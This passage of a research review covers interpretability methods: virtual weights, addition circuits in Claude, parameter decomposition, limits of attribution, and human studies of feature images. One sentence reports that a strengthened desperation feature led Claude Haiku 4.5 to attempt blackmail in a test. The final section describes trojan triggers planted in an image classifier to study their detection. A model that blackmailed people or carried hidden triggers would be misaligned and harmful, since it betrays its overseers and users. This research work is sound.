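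Ranking the game feature's connections by TWERA removed many unrelated ones and kept sensible ones, such as a feature for ultimate frisbee, but it also promoted many connections with extremely small virtual weights. If V is only 0.02 but the source has activation 20 whenever the target is active, TWERA is 0.4, higher than in the first example. The ranking therefore depends heavily on which text the researchers used, and *Circuit Insights* (2025) argues that this makes TWERA less reliable as a method based on weights.

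Olah and colleagues compared such shortcuts in their toy model, where they could measure each weight's true effect on the loss. The shortcuts looked more promising when judged by how much of the total benefit they captured than by how many useful weights they found.

### How Claude adds two numbers

Another way to avoid interference is to study a small set of features involved in the same task. Ameisen and colleagues did this in Claude 3.5 Haiku for the addition of numbers below 100, starting with the sum "calc: 36+59=".

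For each feature active at the equals sign, researchers drew a grid of all 10,000 sums from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99 and marked the sums that activated it. Within this task, the grid describes the feature completely. Diagonal stripes mean that the feature responds to particular totals, and a regular pattern of dots means that it responds to the last digits of the two numbers.

The graph for 36 + 59 has separate pathways for the last digit and the rough size of the answer. Some features detect that one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. They activate a feature for that combination, which activates features for totals ending in 5. Other features detect that the numbers are near 30 and near 59. Further features combine this information, with varying precision, into a total of about 92. Together, the pathways activate a feature for totals ending in 95 and raise the score of the correct answer, 95.

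The features for combinations, which the researchers call lookup-table features, are necessary because of how units add up their inputs. Before the threshold, a feature's value is g(x) + h(y), where g depends on the first number and h on the second. Suppose a feature is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, which both make 5. Since

[g(1) + h(4)] + [g(2) + h(3)] = [g(1) + h(3)] + [g(2) + h(4)],

the feature must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which do not make 5. A feature therefore can't detect a total of 5 in general by reading the two numbers directly. It needs an intermediate step that recognises particular combinations.

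To test the pathways, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the activations of one group of features at a time. Reversing the features for a last digit of 6 weakened the whole last-digit pathway but left most of the rough-size pathway intact. The model then confidently answered 98, as if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9. But reversing the features for a last digit of 9 gave 91 rather than the 92 that the same reasoning would suggest. Reversing the features for rough size didn't affect the last-digit pathway. The two pathways are therefore largely separate, but the graph doesn't predict exactly which wrong answer the model will give.

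The researchers then extended the analysis from one sum to all 10,000. They kept every feature that was active on at least ten sums and examined the virtual weights between those features. Most of the connections made sense, given the grids of the features they linked. For instance, features for saying a number that ends in 5 received input from features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8. Almost no feature represented the complete answer until the last few layers. Nikankin and colleagues had already described arithmetic in language models as a "bag of heuristics", or rough rules that work in parallel, and the virtual weights show how such rules feed into one another.

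The narrow task made the map readable in two ways. First, it excluded most of the features that cause interference. In the 18-layer research model, 2,931 of the 10 million features were prominent in addition, which reduces the possible pairs from 50 trillion to about 4 million. The filter considers each feature separately, so unlike TWERA it can keep a strong negative weight between two features that are never active on the same sum. Second, the grids showed exactly what each feature did. When the researchers worked from ordinary dataset examples, they made many mistakes, such as taking the feature for 6 and 9 to be one for totals ending in 5. Few topics in ordinary language have a complete list of possible inputs, and the researchers found most other global connections hard to understand.

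The perturbation tests covered 36 + 59 and not the larger map, so the evidence that the model uses these connections for other sums is less direct.

### Scoring every weight in a small transformer

Removing a weight and measuring the loss is a better test of whether the weight matters than counting co-activations. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, made this feasible by training a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They trained a transcoder for its MLP layer and rewrote the model as 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, transcoder features and output scores. That is more than 100 times the number of original parameters.

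They gave weights two scores. Effectiveness estimates how much a weight changes the model's output probabilities, whether for better or worse. For a weight w that leads directly to the score of token j, it is

½ w² E[s² p_j (1 − p_j)],

where s is the activation of the source and p_j is the probability of the token. With w = 2 and s = 1, the effectiveness is 0.5 if the token has a probability of one half, but only 0.002 if the probability is 0.001. A large weight may therefore have almost no effect if other parts of the model already make the token very unlikely. Helpfulness is the average increase in loss when the weight is removed, so a harmful weight has a negative score.

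In one example, the model completes the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN". The largest virtual weight from "IN" to an output promotes "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight changes the prediction, the prediction gets worse. It is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting the weights by effectiveness instead of size puts "T" first and "E" second, both plausible ways to continue a word in capitals. This is the first demonstration of a specific interference weight in a trained transformer, and because the weight joins a token to an output, the result doesn't depend on whether the transcoder found the right features.

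Another example shows why reading weights one at a time can mislead. A feature that responds to line breaks in computer code depends on attention to earlier code, although its largest positive weights come from token positions. Those positions also send it information through attention, and the two inputs almost cancel. Strong negative weights from other kinds of white space stop the feature from activating there. The effectiveness score captures this inhibition because, for weights into features, the program recalculates whether the feature would be active without the weight.

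Removing the least effective 70 per cent of the weights raised the loss by only 0.01, from about 3.4, and removing 85 per cent raised it by 0.07. Ranking weights by size was a much worse way to find the ones the model could do without.

But the model that remained was still far from readable. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 48 per cent had a positive average helpfulness, so a map that kept every helpful weight would have well over 100 million connections. The researchers estimate that 2.4 per cent of the weights provide 90 per cent of the total benefit, but that is still about 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. They conclude that a better score would not help much, and that researchers need to find units with fewer useful connections between them.

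### Predicting which features affect behaviour

Imperfect global weights can still be useful for describing individual features. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner consider two features that were active when a Claude model answered a question about the colour of grass. Both responded to green things and promoted words for green, but only one changed the answer when the researchers suppressed it. The connections with the highest TWERA explained the difference, because those from the feature that had no effect led mainly to features for the hexadecimal colour codes used on web pages. When the question asked for the hex value of green, suppressing that feature changed the answer from the code for green to the code for blue.

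The researchers collected ten groups of three to five similar features, in which only one feature per group changed the model's answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group using different information. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and random guessing would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
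| Dataset examples | 0.457 |
| Dataset examples and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Dataset examples and later features ranked by TWERA | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Dataset examples alone were only slightly better than guessing, so graph node labels based on them may be unreliable. Adding the connections helped modestly, but the test had only ten groups. The researchers also used the method on features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5. Only one candidate had connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than discussing it. It was also the only one that led the model to attempt blackmail in a test scenario when the researchers strengthened it.

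### Decomposing the weights themselves

All the maps so far connect features that researchers found by analysing activations. Parameter decomposition instead divides the weights into parts that the network uses for different purposes. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that if training writes mechanisms into the weights, the weights are a natural place to look for them.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first such method, which expresses the network as a sum of components, each with as many parameters as the whole network. This takes too much memory for large models. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) needs less memory because it splits each weight matrix into rank-one matrices called subcomponents. Each subcomponent responds to a single direction in the matrix's input and produces output along a single direction.

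In the toy network, the matrix that computes the inputs to h1 and h2 from x1 and x2 has rows (2, −1) and (0, 1). One way to split it is to give each row its own subcomponent. At (2, 1), the second subcomponent adds 1 to h2's input, but the constant subtracts 1, so h2 is zero with or without the subcomponent, which is therefore unimportant on this input. At (2, 2) the subcomponent is necessary, because h2 is active. In this example each subcomponent matches one neuron, but in general subcomponents can spread over several neurons or attention heads.

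Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a complete but small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Their method trains the subcomponents together with a second network that estimates how important each subcomponent is at each token. The training rewards decompositions that need few subcomponents on any one input, and it checks that the model's output stays the same when any combination of the unimportant ones is partly or fully removed.

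Testing combinations matters because two subcomponents can cancel each other out. If one adds 3 to a score and another subtracts 3, removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a test that only removed them together would miss their effects. Removing just one changes the score by 3. There are too many combinations to try them all, so the program tests random ones and also searches for those whose removal changes the network's output most.

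The method used about 10,000 subcomponents to decompose the model's 24 weight matrices, and on average 205 of them were important at each token. Providing more subcomponents did not increase the number used, whereas transcoders tended to split their features further when they had room for more. This is encouraging for a global map because the number of parts seems to depend on the model rather than on a setting the researchers choose.

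Bushnaq and colleagues also drew attribution graphs between subcomponents. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.59. If the program only has to reproduce this prediction using the subcomponents it keeps, it finds a graph of six. One path carries the information that the princess is female, and another uses "lost" to suggest that a pronoun will follow. With only these six, the probability rises to 0.90, but it falls below 0.0005 when the program restores the combination of other subcomponents that most harms the prediction. The graph therefore leaves out whatever normally suppresses competing predictions. A graph that can withstand such combinations has 150 subcomponents, and even then the probability falls to 0.44. Of these 150, 95 appear at the same positions in the graph for "The prince lost".

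As a practical test, the researchers edited one subcomponent so that the model completed text emoticons with a surprised face. The edit worked, but a conventional fine-tuning method using 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects. They had also chosen the task because the model had a few subcomponents devoted to emoticons.

The decomposition is still approximate. When the model runs with only the subcomponents marked as important, it performs about as well as the original did after 12 per cent of its training. A longer search for damaging combinations finds some that break the model completely. Olah and colleagues question whether a network's weights are always a sum of separate mechanisms. Suppose a network has to double two features that it stores as f1 − f2. A single weight of 2 doubles both, but adding one weight of 2 for each feature would give 4. Turner and colleagues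 point out that the approach does not avoid interference, because subcomponents in different layers also communicate through the crowded residual stream.

### What attention leaves out

Virtual weights cover only what happens at one token, so they leave out information that attention moves between tokens. For a given attention head, researchers can calculate a fixed weight from a feature at one token to a feature at another, but the weight's effect depends on how strongly the head attends, which changes from prompt to prompt. Information can also pass through several heads in turn, which multiplies the number of possible paths.

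A complete map would therefore have to explain where each head attends. As in HeadVis, an attention score splits into contributions from pairs of features, one at each token. But 10 million features could form up to 100 trillion pairs for each head. In July 2025, Anthropic published a method that adds such explanations to attribution graphs, but those graphs describe single prompts. The one-layer study calculated fixed weights for attention, between pairs of tokens and positions, but its model had only four heads.

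Parameter decomposition may offer a smaller set of pairs. In the second attention layer of their model, Bushnaq and colleagues found 15 subcomponents in use for queries and 48 for keys, or 720 pairs. One pair acts across several heads and has a strong positive effect on attention between nearby tokens, but a weak or negative effect at greater distances. Removing its query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing any other query subcomponent had little effect. A map that treated each head separately would have split this mechanism into several pieces. So far, the researchers have worked out three such attention behaviours, mainly in that layer.

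## What theory guarantees about these explanations

Most of the graphs and maps described so far label a unit with inputs that activate it strongly. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) asked in *Don't trust your eyes* what a reader can reliably conclude from such inputs. In their definition, a reader who understands a unit can predict its activation on new inputs.

### Predicting a unit from its extremes

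The theorems treat a unit as a function f whose inputs and activation all lie between 0 and 1. A perfect feature visualisation gives the reader the inputs with the highest and lowest activations, along with those two activations, f_max and f_min. The reader then uses a rule, called a decoder, to predict the activation for every other input from this information. The decoder's score is its largest error on any input.

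A decoder that ignores the images and always predicts the midpoint between f_min and f_max is never wrong by more than half the range, (f_max − f_min)/2. Geirhos and colleagues prove that no decoder can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks, because for any unit and any decoder, there is another possible unit with the same extremes on which the decoder is wrong by at least half the range on some input.

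The proof uses two functions with the same extreme inputs and values. One stays at f_min until halfway between the two inputs, then rises to f_max. The other rises to f_max by the halfway point and stays there. The decoder has the same information about both functions, so it must make the same prediction for both. At the halfway point, where one function is at f_min and the other at f_max, that prediction must be wrong for at least one of them by at least half the range. Both functions are piecewise linear, so a ReLU network can represent them exactly. Neither ever decreases, so knowing that a unit is monotonic doesn't help.

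The flat stretches give these functions several equally extreme inputs, which a reader might notice after seeing several feature images. But the same problem occurs without them. Compare these two functions of a single input:

- f(x) = x
- g(x) = 0.01x up to x = 0.99, then a steep straight line to 1 at x = 1

The functions f and g both have their only minimum at x = 0 and their only maximum at x = 1, with activations of 0 and 1. At x = 0.9, f is 0.9 and g is 0.009. A decoder that predicts 0.9 is right about f but wrong by 0.891 about g, while one that predicts 0.4545 is wrong by 0.4455 about both. From these extremes alone, the reader can't tell whether the activation at 0.9 is closer to the maximum or the minimum, which is the easiest question that Geirhos and colleagues consider.

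| What the reader knows about the unit | Can the reader predict its activation? | Can the reader tell whether it is closer to the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It belongs to a neural network, trained or not | No | No |
| It is piecewise linear, or monotonic | No | No |
| It is convex (it never rises above a straight line between two of its points) | No, but the proven minimum error is a quarter of the range | No |
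| Its slope never exceeds a known limit | No | Only if the limit is small |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | Not in general | Not in general |
| It is a straight-line function of one input | Yes, exactly | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes, exactly | Yes |

In the example, a slope limit of 1 would rule out every function except f. A limit of 1.5 would guarantee an activation of at least 0.85 at x = 0.9, but at x = 0.5 it would allow any activation from 0.25 to 0.75. At a limit of 2, once again no decoder can guarantee a better result than the midpoint guess.

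Even for a weighted sum, which is about the simplest unit a network could have, knowing where the minimum and maximum occur and their values may not reveal how the unit responds to other inputs. Suppose a unit has its minimum of 0 at (0, 1) and its maximum of 1 at (1, 0). Both 0.99x1 − 0.01x2 + 0.01 and 0.01x1 − 0.99x2 + 0.99 fit this description, but the first responds almost entirely to x1 and the second almost entirely to the absence of x2. At (1, 1) they give 0.99 and 0.01.

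### How far the theorems reach

These worst-case results show that feature images alone can't guarantee accurate predictions, but not that the images mislead people about typical trained units. Geirhos and colleagues argue that training could easily produce functions as simple as the ones in their proofs. How often it does is an open problem, and solving it would require a much better understanding of which functions training tends to produce.

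The score also depends on the decoder's single worst input, so a decoder could be accurate on every photograph and still fail because of one strange image. The example with f and g is more serious because the two functions differ by more than 0.5 on almost half of the possible inputs.

People can still do better than chance. A reader who assumes that activation falls gradually as an input becomes less like the feature image will be right about f and wrong about g. If most trained units resemble f, this assumption will usually be right, although the images don't show which kind a given unit is.

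The theorems also assume that the reader has only the extremes, but researchers usually look at dataset examples too. Geirhos and colleagues say that their results extend to the strongest dataset examples, because two simple functions can share their five or ten highest peaks and still behave differently near them. Examples with moderate activations are more useful. A single data point at x = 0.5 would distinguish f, which is 0.5 there, from g, which is 0.005. A reader who could interpret the weights could also tell the two functions apart. Geirhos and colleagues also tested feature images on the trained network Inception-V1. They recommend using the images to explore a network and other methods to confirm what researchers infer from them.

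### The same attribution for opposite behaviours

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a similar limit for attribution methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on some baseline inputs. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would receive. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a popular method that averages a feature's effect over different combinations of the other features.

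For example, take two models with one input, a baseline of 0 and an actual input of 2:

- A(x) = x
- B(x) = 3x up to x = 1, then 4 − x

Both models output 0 at the baseline and 2 at the actual input, so any complete method gives x an attribution of 2 in both. But raising x slightly from 2 raises A's output and lowers B's. A positive attribution therefore doesn't show that increasing an input would increase the output.

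Bilodeau and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose someone uses only the attribution to decide which of two behaviours a model has near a given input. Their guaranteed probabilities of recognising each behaviour can't add up to more than 1, which tossing a coin already achieves. The proof requires that the model could be any of a fairly rich set of piecewise linear functions, which neural networks can represent, and that the baseline includes inputs outside the region of interest. It doesn't apply if the model is known to be linear. It also doesn't apply to the plain gradient for sufficiently small changes in the input. At x = 2, for example, the gradient is 1 for A and −1 for B.

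Bilodeau and colleagues also provide evidence about average cases, which the theorems on feature images lack. They prove that, for a simple family of one-input models with a randomly chosen coefficient, the sign of the attribution differs from the sign of the local slope between 25 and 50 per cent of the time. They then trained networks on eight standard datasets and changed one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients predicted whether increasing a feature would raise the output about as accurately as random guessing. Gradients and other local methods sometimes did better on tabular data, but no method did much better than chance on images. Each image feature was a single pixel, however, so the experiments don't show how well attribution works for whole objects or hidden units.

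The recommended alternative is to define the question precisely and run the model many times on altered inputs, much like a perturbation test.

The theorem could also apply to concept graphs that use integrated gradients between hidden layers, if the layers in between can compute a rich enough set of functions. The theorem is less of a problem for circuit tracing, because the edges there are linear in the local replacement model.

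Local explanations can be uninformative even when many are combined. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation informative if it rules out some possible pattern of predictions on a random sample of inputs. They prove that gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, because a small change to the function near one point can give the gradient any value there without changing the predictions on the sample. Their results concern tabular data and also hold for any finite number of explanations.

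When inputs are correlated, equally accurate models can rely on different ones. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of such inputs by importance can be faithful, stable and complete at the same time. The proof checker Lean has verified the result.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

Several circuits in a network can reproduce the same behaviour, so finding one does not show that it is the mechanism. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such explanations are unique, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The researchers ran each possible circuit on its own, with the rest of the network removed, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly.

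Each circuit also had many interpretations. For example, XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", which use different intermediate steps. On average, there were 536 ways to assign logic gates to a circuit's neurons that were consistent with their activations. Across all the circuits, that makes about 45,500 explanations of one very small network, although many presumably differ only in minor details.

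The number of explanations grew with the size of the network, from a median of 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. No network had exactly one explanation. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. Language models learn far more tasks, so counts from toy networks may not carry over to them.

However, Chen, Jin and colleagues (*All Circuits Lead to Rome*, 2026) found two very different circuits in the language model GPT-2 for the same task, completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. They searched for a set of connections that could do this with all the others set to zero, then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and both always preferred the right name. They shared only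 96 connections, or 4.1 per cent of all those in either circuit.

An even smaller circuit, with three connections, chose the right name 86.7 per cent of the time. Removing any one of the three from the full model left its accuracy at 99.8 per cent or higher, while removing any two reduced it to about 31 per cent. Someone who tested the connections by removing one at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered.

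Chen and colleagues also prove that such alternatives exist under certain assumptions. If each connection adds a roughly fixed amount to the output, a large network has so many combinations of connections that very different ones add up to nearly the same total. Small differences between the totals don't change the model's answer if it scores clearly higher than the other answers.

The amount of overlap depends on how strictly researchers define success. With another search method, the two least similar circuits shared 6 per cent of their connections when circuits only had to choose the right name, and 34 per cent when they had to match the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens. A circuit that can do a task alone may not be the one the full model relies on most. Chen and colleagues still consider the circuits meaningful, but regard each as one of several ways the model can do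 the task.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that structurally different circuits were also interchangeable in Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. It leaves open whether circuits made of learned features are interchangeable too. An attribution graph's edges are well defined once researchers choose a transcoder, but a different transcoder can give a different graph, as it did for the prompt about Copenhagen.

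Confidence may affect how many alternatives there are. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected 12 neurons for each of several two-step questions in three small language models and tested all 4,096 subsets. One question asked who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. Replacing the neurons' activations with those from a question about the main character changed the preferred answer from "Scar" to "Simba". In one model, replacing the activations of four of the 12 neurons was enough.

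Across the three models, the full group changed the preferred answer in 28 cases. In 17 of them, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model was less confident, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was more confident. Yavuz chose the confidence threshold after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs to be tested on new cases.

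Méloux and colleagues point out that uniqueness may not matter if an explanation only has to help someone predict or control a model. It matters more to someone who disables a circuit to remove a harmful behaviour, because another circuit may still produce that behaviour.

### Building networks with known structure

Geirhos and colleagues see two possible remedies: abandon activation maximisation, or make stronger assumptions about the network, for instance by designing its units to behave more simply. They found some preliminary support for the second in 84 units of Inception-V1. The less the direction of optimisation changed over the first steps, the better people had been at predicting the unit's behaviour from feature images, with a rank correlation of −0.36. But the distance of the whole optimisation path from a straight line showed no such relationship.

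Theory about attribution supports the same remedy. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients become informative if their size and rate of change have known limits. SHAP, which is uninformative for decision trees of unrestricted depth, becomes informative when their depth is limited.

However, a simpler structure doesn't necessarily lead to a single circuit. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) examined language models that other researchers had trained to have few non-zero weights. One had only 3.7 million non-zero weights among its 110 million parameters. These sparse models still used different circuits for different prompt templates.

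## Experiments with people who read feature images

The theorems on extremes leave open how well people predict the behaviour of trained units, which researchers have measured directly since 2020. Barez and colleagues define the usefulness of an explanation as

P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it).

If people are right 80 per cent of the time with feature images and 60 per cent without them, the images raise accuracy by 20 percentage points. Experiments also need to compare feature images with dataset examples.

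### Choosing the photograph that activates a unit more

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reported the first such experiment on units inside a network. It tested channels of InceptionV1, using feature images made with the 2017 method. In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a channel and nine that activated it least. The participant then chose which of two new photographs also activated the channel strongly. The two photographs came from opposite ends of the channel's activation range, and guessing would be right half the time.

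Ten participants chose correctly 82 per cent of the time with feature images and 92 per cent of the time with dataset examples. Without any reference images they were close to chance, so feature images raised their accuracy by about 30 percentage points. Participants were also more confident with dataset examples than with feature images, and about 3.7 seconds faster when they answered correctly.

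A second experiment, with 23 participants, varied the number and type of reference images.

| Reference images | Feature images (% correct) | Dataset examples (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| One strongly activating | 64 | 73 |
| Nine strongly and nine weakly activating | 72 | 91 |

The second row repeats the conditions of the first experiment, but the score for feature images is ten points lower, so the size of their benefit is uncertain. Dataset examples helped more than feature images in every arrangement the researchers tried, for both experts and lay people. Channels chosen because their feature images looked clear were not significantly easier than randomly chosen ones.

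One objection is that dataset examples have an unfair advantage because the photographs participants choose between are also natural images. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a unit behaves on natural inputs. That reply is reasonable for someone studying a classifier's normal behaviour, but less so for someone looking for failures that do not appear in the available photographs.

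The researchers made the task as easy as they could, so the scores are closer to an upper limit than to typical performance. Short trials also don't measure what an expert learns from hours of work with feature images, weights and other tools, or whether the images suggest good hypotheses. The baseball-like picture in the activation atlas, for instance, led to a successful test. A picture can suggest a good hypothesis even if it is a poor guide to a unit's activations.

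### Covering part of a photograph

Defenders of feature images argue, as *Feature Visualization* does, that optimisation separates the causes of an activation from things that merely occur alongside them. If so, people who have seen feature images should be better at predicting how the activation changes when part of a photograph is removed.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this prediction on InceptionV1 in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They took photographs that strongly activated a channel and made two copies of each, covering a different part of each copy with a plain square 90 pixels wide. One square reduced the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation. Each of five groups of 50 people saw a different type of reference image,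 or none.

People with no reference images were right 60 per cent of the time. Those with feature images scored about 67 per cent, and those with dataset examples, or a mixture of the two, did about as well. A simple rule, choosing the copy in which the main object was more visible, scored 63 per cent without any reference images. Accuracy varied much more between channels than between types of reference image.

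This result counts against the defenders' claim, but the test may not have been sensitive enough to detect a modest advantage. One group saw dataset examples with everything blurred except the region that mattered most, which shows the cause almost directly, yet their scores were no better. Even the two lead researchers, who had designed the task, scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the other participants. A large square can also cover both a cause and something that usually appears with it, such as a dog's ear and the fur around it, and then telling them apart doesn't help. The defenders may still be right about units whose dataset examples always show the same two things, like the dog and the tennis ball. But for typical units, the experiment gives no evidence that feature images convey causes better than dataset examples do.

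### Newer networks and weaker activations

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel repeated the task of choosing between two photographs for 767 units in nine networks, with more than 1,900 participants. The networks ranged from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million parameters, to a ConvNeXt with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million.

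With dataset examples, people scored around 80 per cent on every network, and no network was easier to interpret than InceptionV1. Feature images were less helpful than dataset examples in every network where the two were compared. The researchers did not make feature images for vision transformers because no method was generally accepted at the time. Feature images worked better for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples than for an ordinary one, which fits the suggestion that adversarial patterns cause some of the noise in these images. Dataset examples were still far more helpful for both versions.

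The researchers then made the task slightly harder for two of the networks. They replaced the most extreme photographs with ones near the 99th percentile of a unit's activations, which still activate the unit more than almost all others do. Accuracy with feature images fell close to chance. Accuracy with dataset examples also fell sharply, and fell further at the 95th percentile. People can therefore learn little from either type of image about how a unit responds to most photographs, which is a serious limitation for anyone who uses these images to label the nodes of a graph.

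The task also has a flaw. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) replaced the strongly activating reference images with ones from the middle of each unit's range, which should carry almost no information. People still chose correctly 60.0 per cent of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for a vision transformer, apparently by rejecting the photograph that looked more like the weakly activating images. The ResNet-50 had the higher score in the 2023 study, 83 per cent to the transformer's 80, but the transformer is ahead relative to these new baselines, by 27 points to 23.

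Small differences between networks are therefore unreliable. The advantage of dataset examples over feature images is more reliable, because Borowski and colleagues also found it when participants saw a single strongly activating image and could not answer by elimination.

Colin and colleagues designed two tasks without this shortcut and used them to compare learned features from six vision transformers. For each feature, participants saw a MACO image, nine dataset examples and heat maps of where the feature was active. In one task, they clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. A score of 50 is chance level.

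| Vision transformer | Median score for clicks |
|---|---|
| Larger model trained on labelled images | 86 |
| Smaller model trained on labelled images | 80.3 |
| CLIP | 79.7 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 |
| DINOv2 | 71 |

Models whose features were active in small, well-defined areas tended to score higher. In the other task, participants described each feature in words and rated their confidence. They were most confident about DINOv2's features, but their descriptions of those features agreed least with one another. Confidence is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether people understand a feature. The MACO images may have helped, but participants saw all three types of evidence together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

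### An automatic measure for vision units

Experiments with people are too expensive to cover whole networks. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with DreamSim, a model trained to judge how similar two images look to people. Let q⁺ and q⁻ be the photographs with high and low activations, and E⁺ and E⁻ the strongly and weakly activating reference images. If s(q, E) is the average similarity of a photograph to a set of references, the estimated probability of choosing correctly is

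p = σ(α[(s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)) − (s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻))]),

where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and α sets how strongly the choice depends on similarity. Suppose q⁺ has a similarity of 0.6 to the strong references and 0.3 to the weak ones, while q⁻ has similarities of 0.35 and 0.4. The expression in square brackets is 0.3 − (−0.05) = 0.35. With α = 6, p is 0.89. A unit's machine interpretability score is the average of p over 20 pairs of photographs.

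The score correlated at 0.80 with people's accuracy on individual units, close to the limit of about 0.82 set by noise in the human data. The researchers also selected the untested units with the highest and lowest scores from two networks, and 236 new participants found the high-scoring units much easier than the low-scoring ones.

They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks, which would have cost over a billion dollars with human participants. Average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and InceptionV1 scored highest. Networks that classified images more accurately tended to have lower scores (correlation −0.54). In a ResNet-50 that the researchers trained themselves, the score rose sharply during the first pass through the data, then declined as accuracy improved. They suggest that the network first learns simple features, such as colour detectors, and later replaces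 them with more complex ones.

However, the automatic measure has the same flaw as the task it imitates. If the strong references in the example were uninformative, so that both photographs had a similarity of 0.4 to them, the expression in brackets would be (0.4 − 0.3) − (0.4 − 0.4) = 0.1, and p would still be 0.65. Even the untrained ResNet-50 scored above chance. A high score therefore shows only that a unit's extreme images look alike, not that people understand the unit. The main results also use dataset examples, so they are not evidence for feature images.

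Other measures of interpretability give different results on its link with accuracy. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) uses automatic scores that correlated with human judgements at above 0.74, and reports that smaller, less accurate convolutional networks are usually less interpretable. Colin and colleagues found no significant relationship, but they tested only six models, too few to rule one out.

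### Finding planted triggers

Predicting activations is rarely a goal in itself. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested whether visualisations help people find a fault in a network. They planted 12 faults, known as trojans, in a ResNet-50 by retraining it on altered data. Each trojan makes the network give a particular wrong answer when a trigger is present. There were four trojans of each type:

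| Type of trigger | Example | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | A smiley emoji pasted onto the photograph | Bullfrog |
| Style | The photograph redrawn with the texture of elephant skin | Ice cream |
| Natural feature | A fork somewhere in the photograph | Cicada |

For each trojan, nine tools produced ten images each. The researchers recruited 1,000 people, assigned 100 to each tool, and showed the remaining 100 the images from all nine. Participants had to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time.

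No single tool helped people succeed more than half the time on average. Feature images made with the 2017 Fourier method were among the worst, while class images that a small network generated from pixel positions were among the best. The small-network method still maximised the class score, so the Fourier method's poor result does not show that activation maximisation works badly in general. Images of hidden neurons were less useful than images of the class, probably because the network detected a trigger through several neurons together, many of which also responded to irrelevant things.

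Tools that searched for patches that change the network's answer when pasted onto other photographs also did well. People did best when they saw the images from all nine tools, but the margin was not statistically significant. None of the tools reliably revealed the style triggers.

The researchers tested 16 attribution methods on photographs that already contained a patch trigger, and most struggled to locate the trigger better than a simple edge detector did.

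*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes later attempts on the same benchmark. A new image generator beat the previous best score of 49 per cent. Entrants also had to name four secret natural triggers by any means they liked, and two of the five entries found all four. These were the new generator and TextCAVs, which used lists of words instead of pictures. Both compared the altered network with a clean one, which may not be possible when a fault arises during ordinary training. Style triggers remained hard to identify, and *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) confirms that another entry, designed for patches, performed poorly on them.

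One entry optimised class images with very few constraints. Its developers found that maximising the class score tended to hide the trigger behind stronger, legitimate features of the class, so they changed the objective. Using feature images to look for faults generally presents this difficulty, because a fault need not be what a class or unit responds to most strongly.

The benchmark is probably easier than real debugging because planted triggers tend to have unusually strong effects, and participants only had to recognise the answer in a list. But it tests a use for which synthetic images have an advantage over dataset examples, which can't show a patch that is absent from the data.

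### Newer images, written descriptions and attribution graphs

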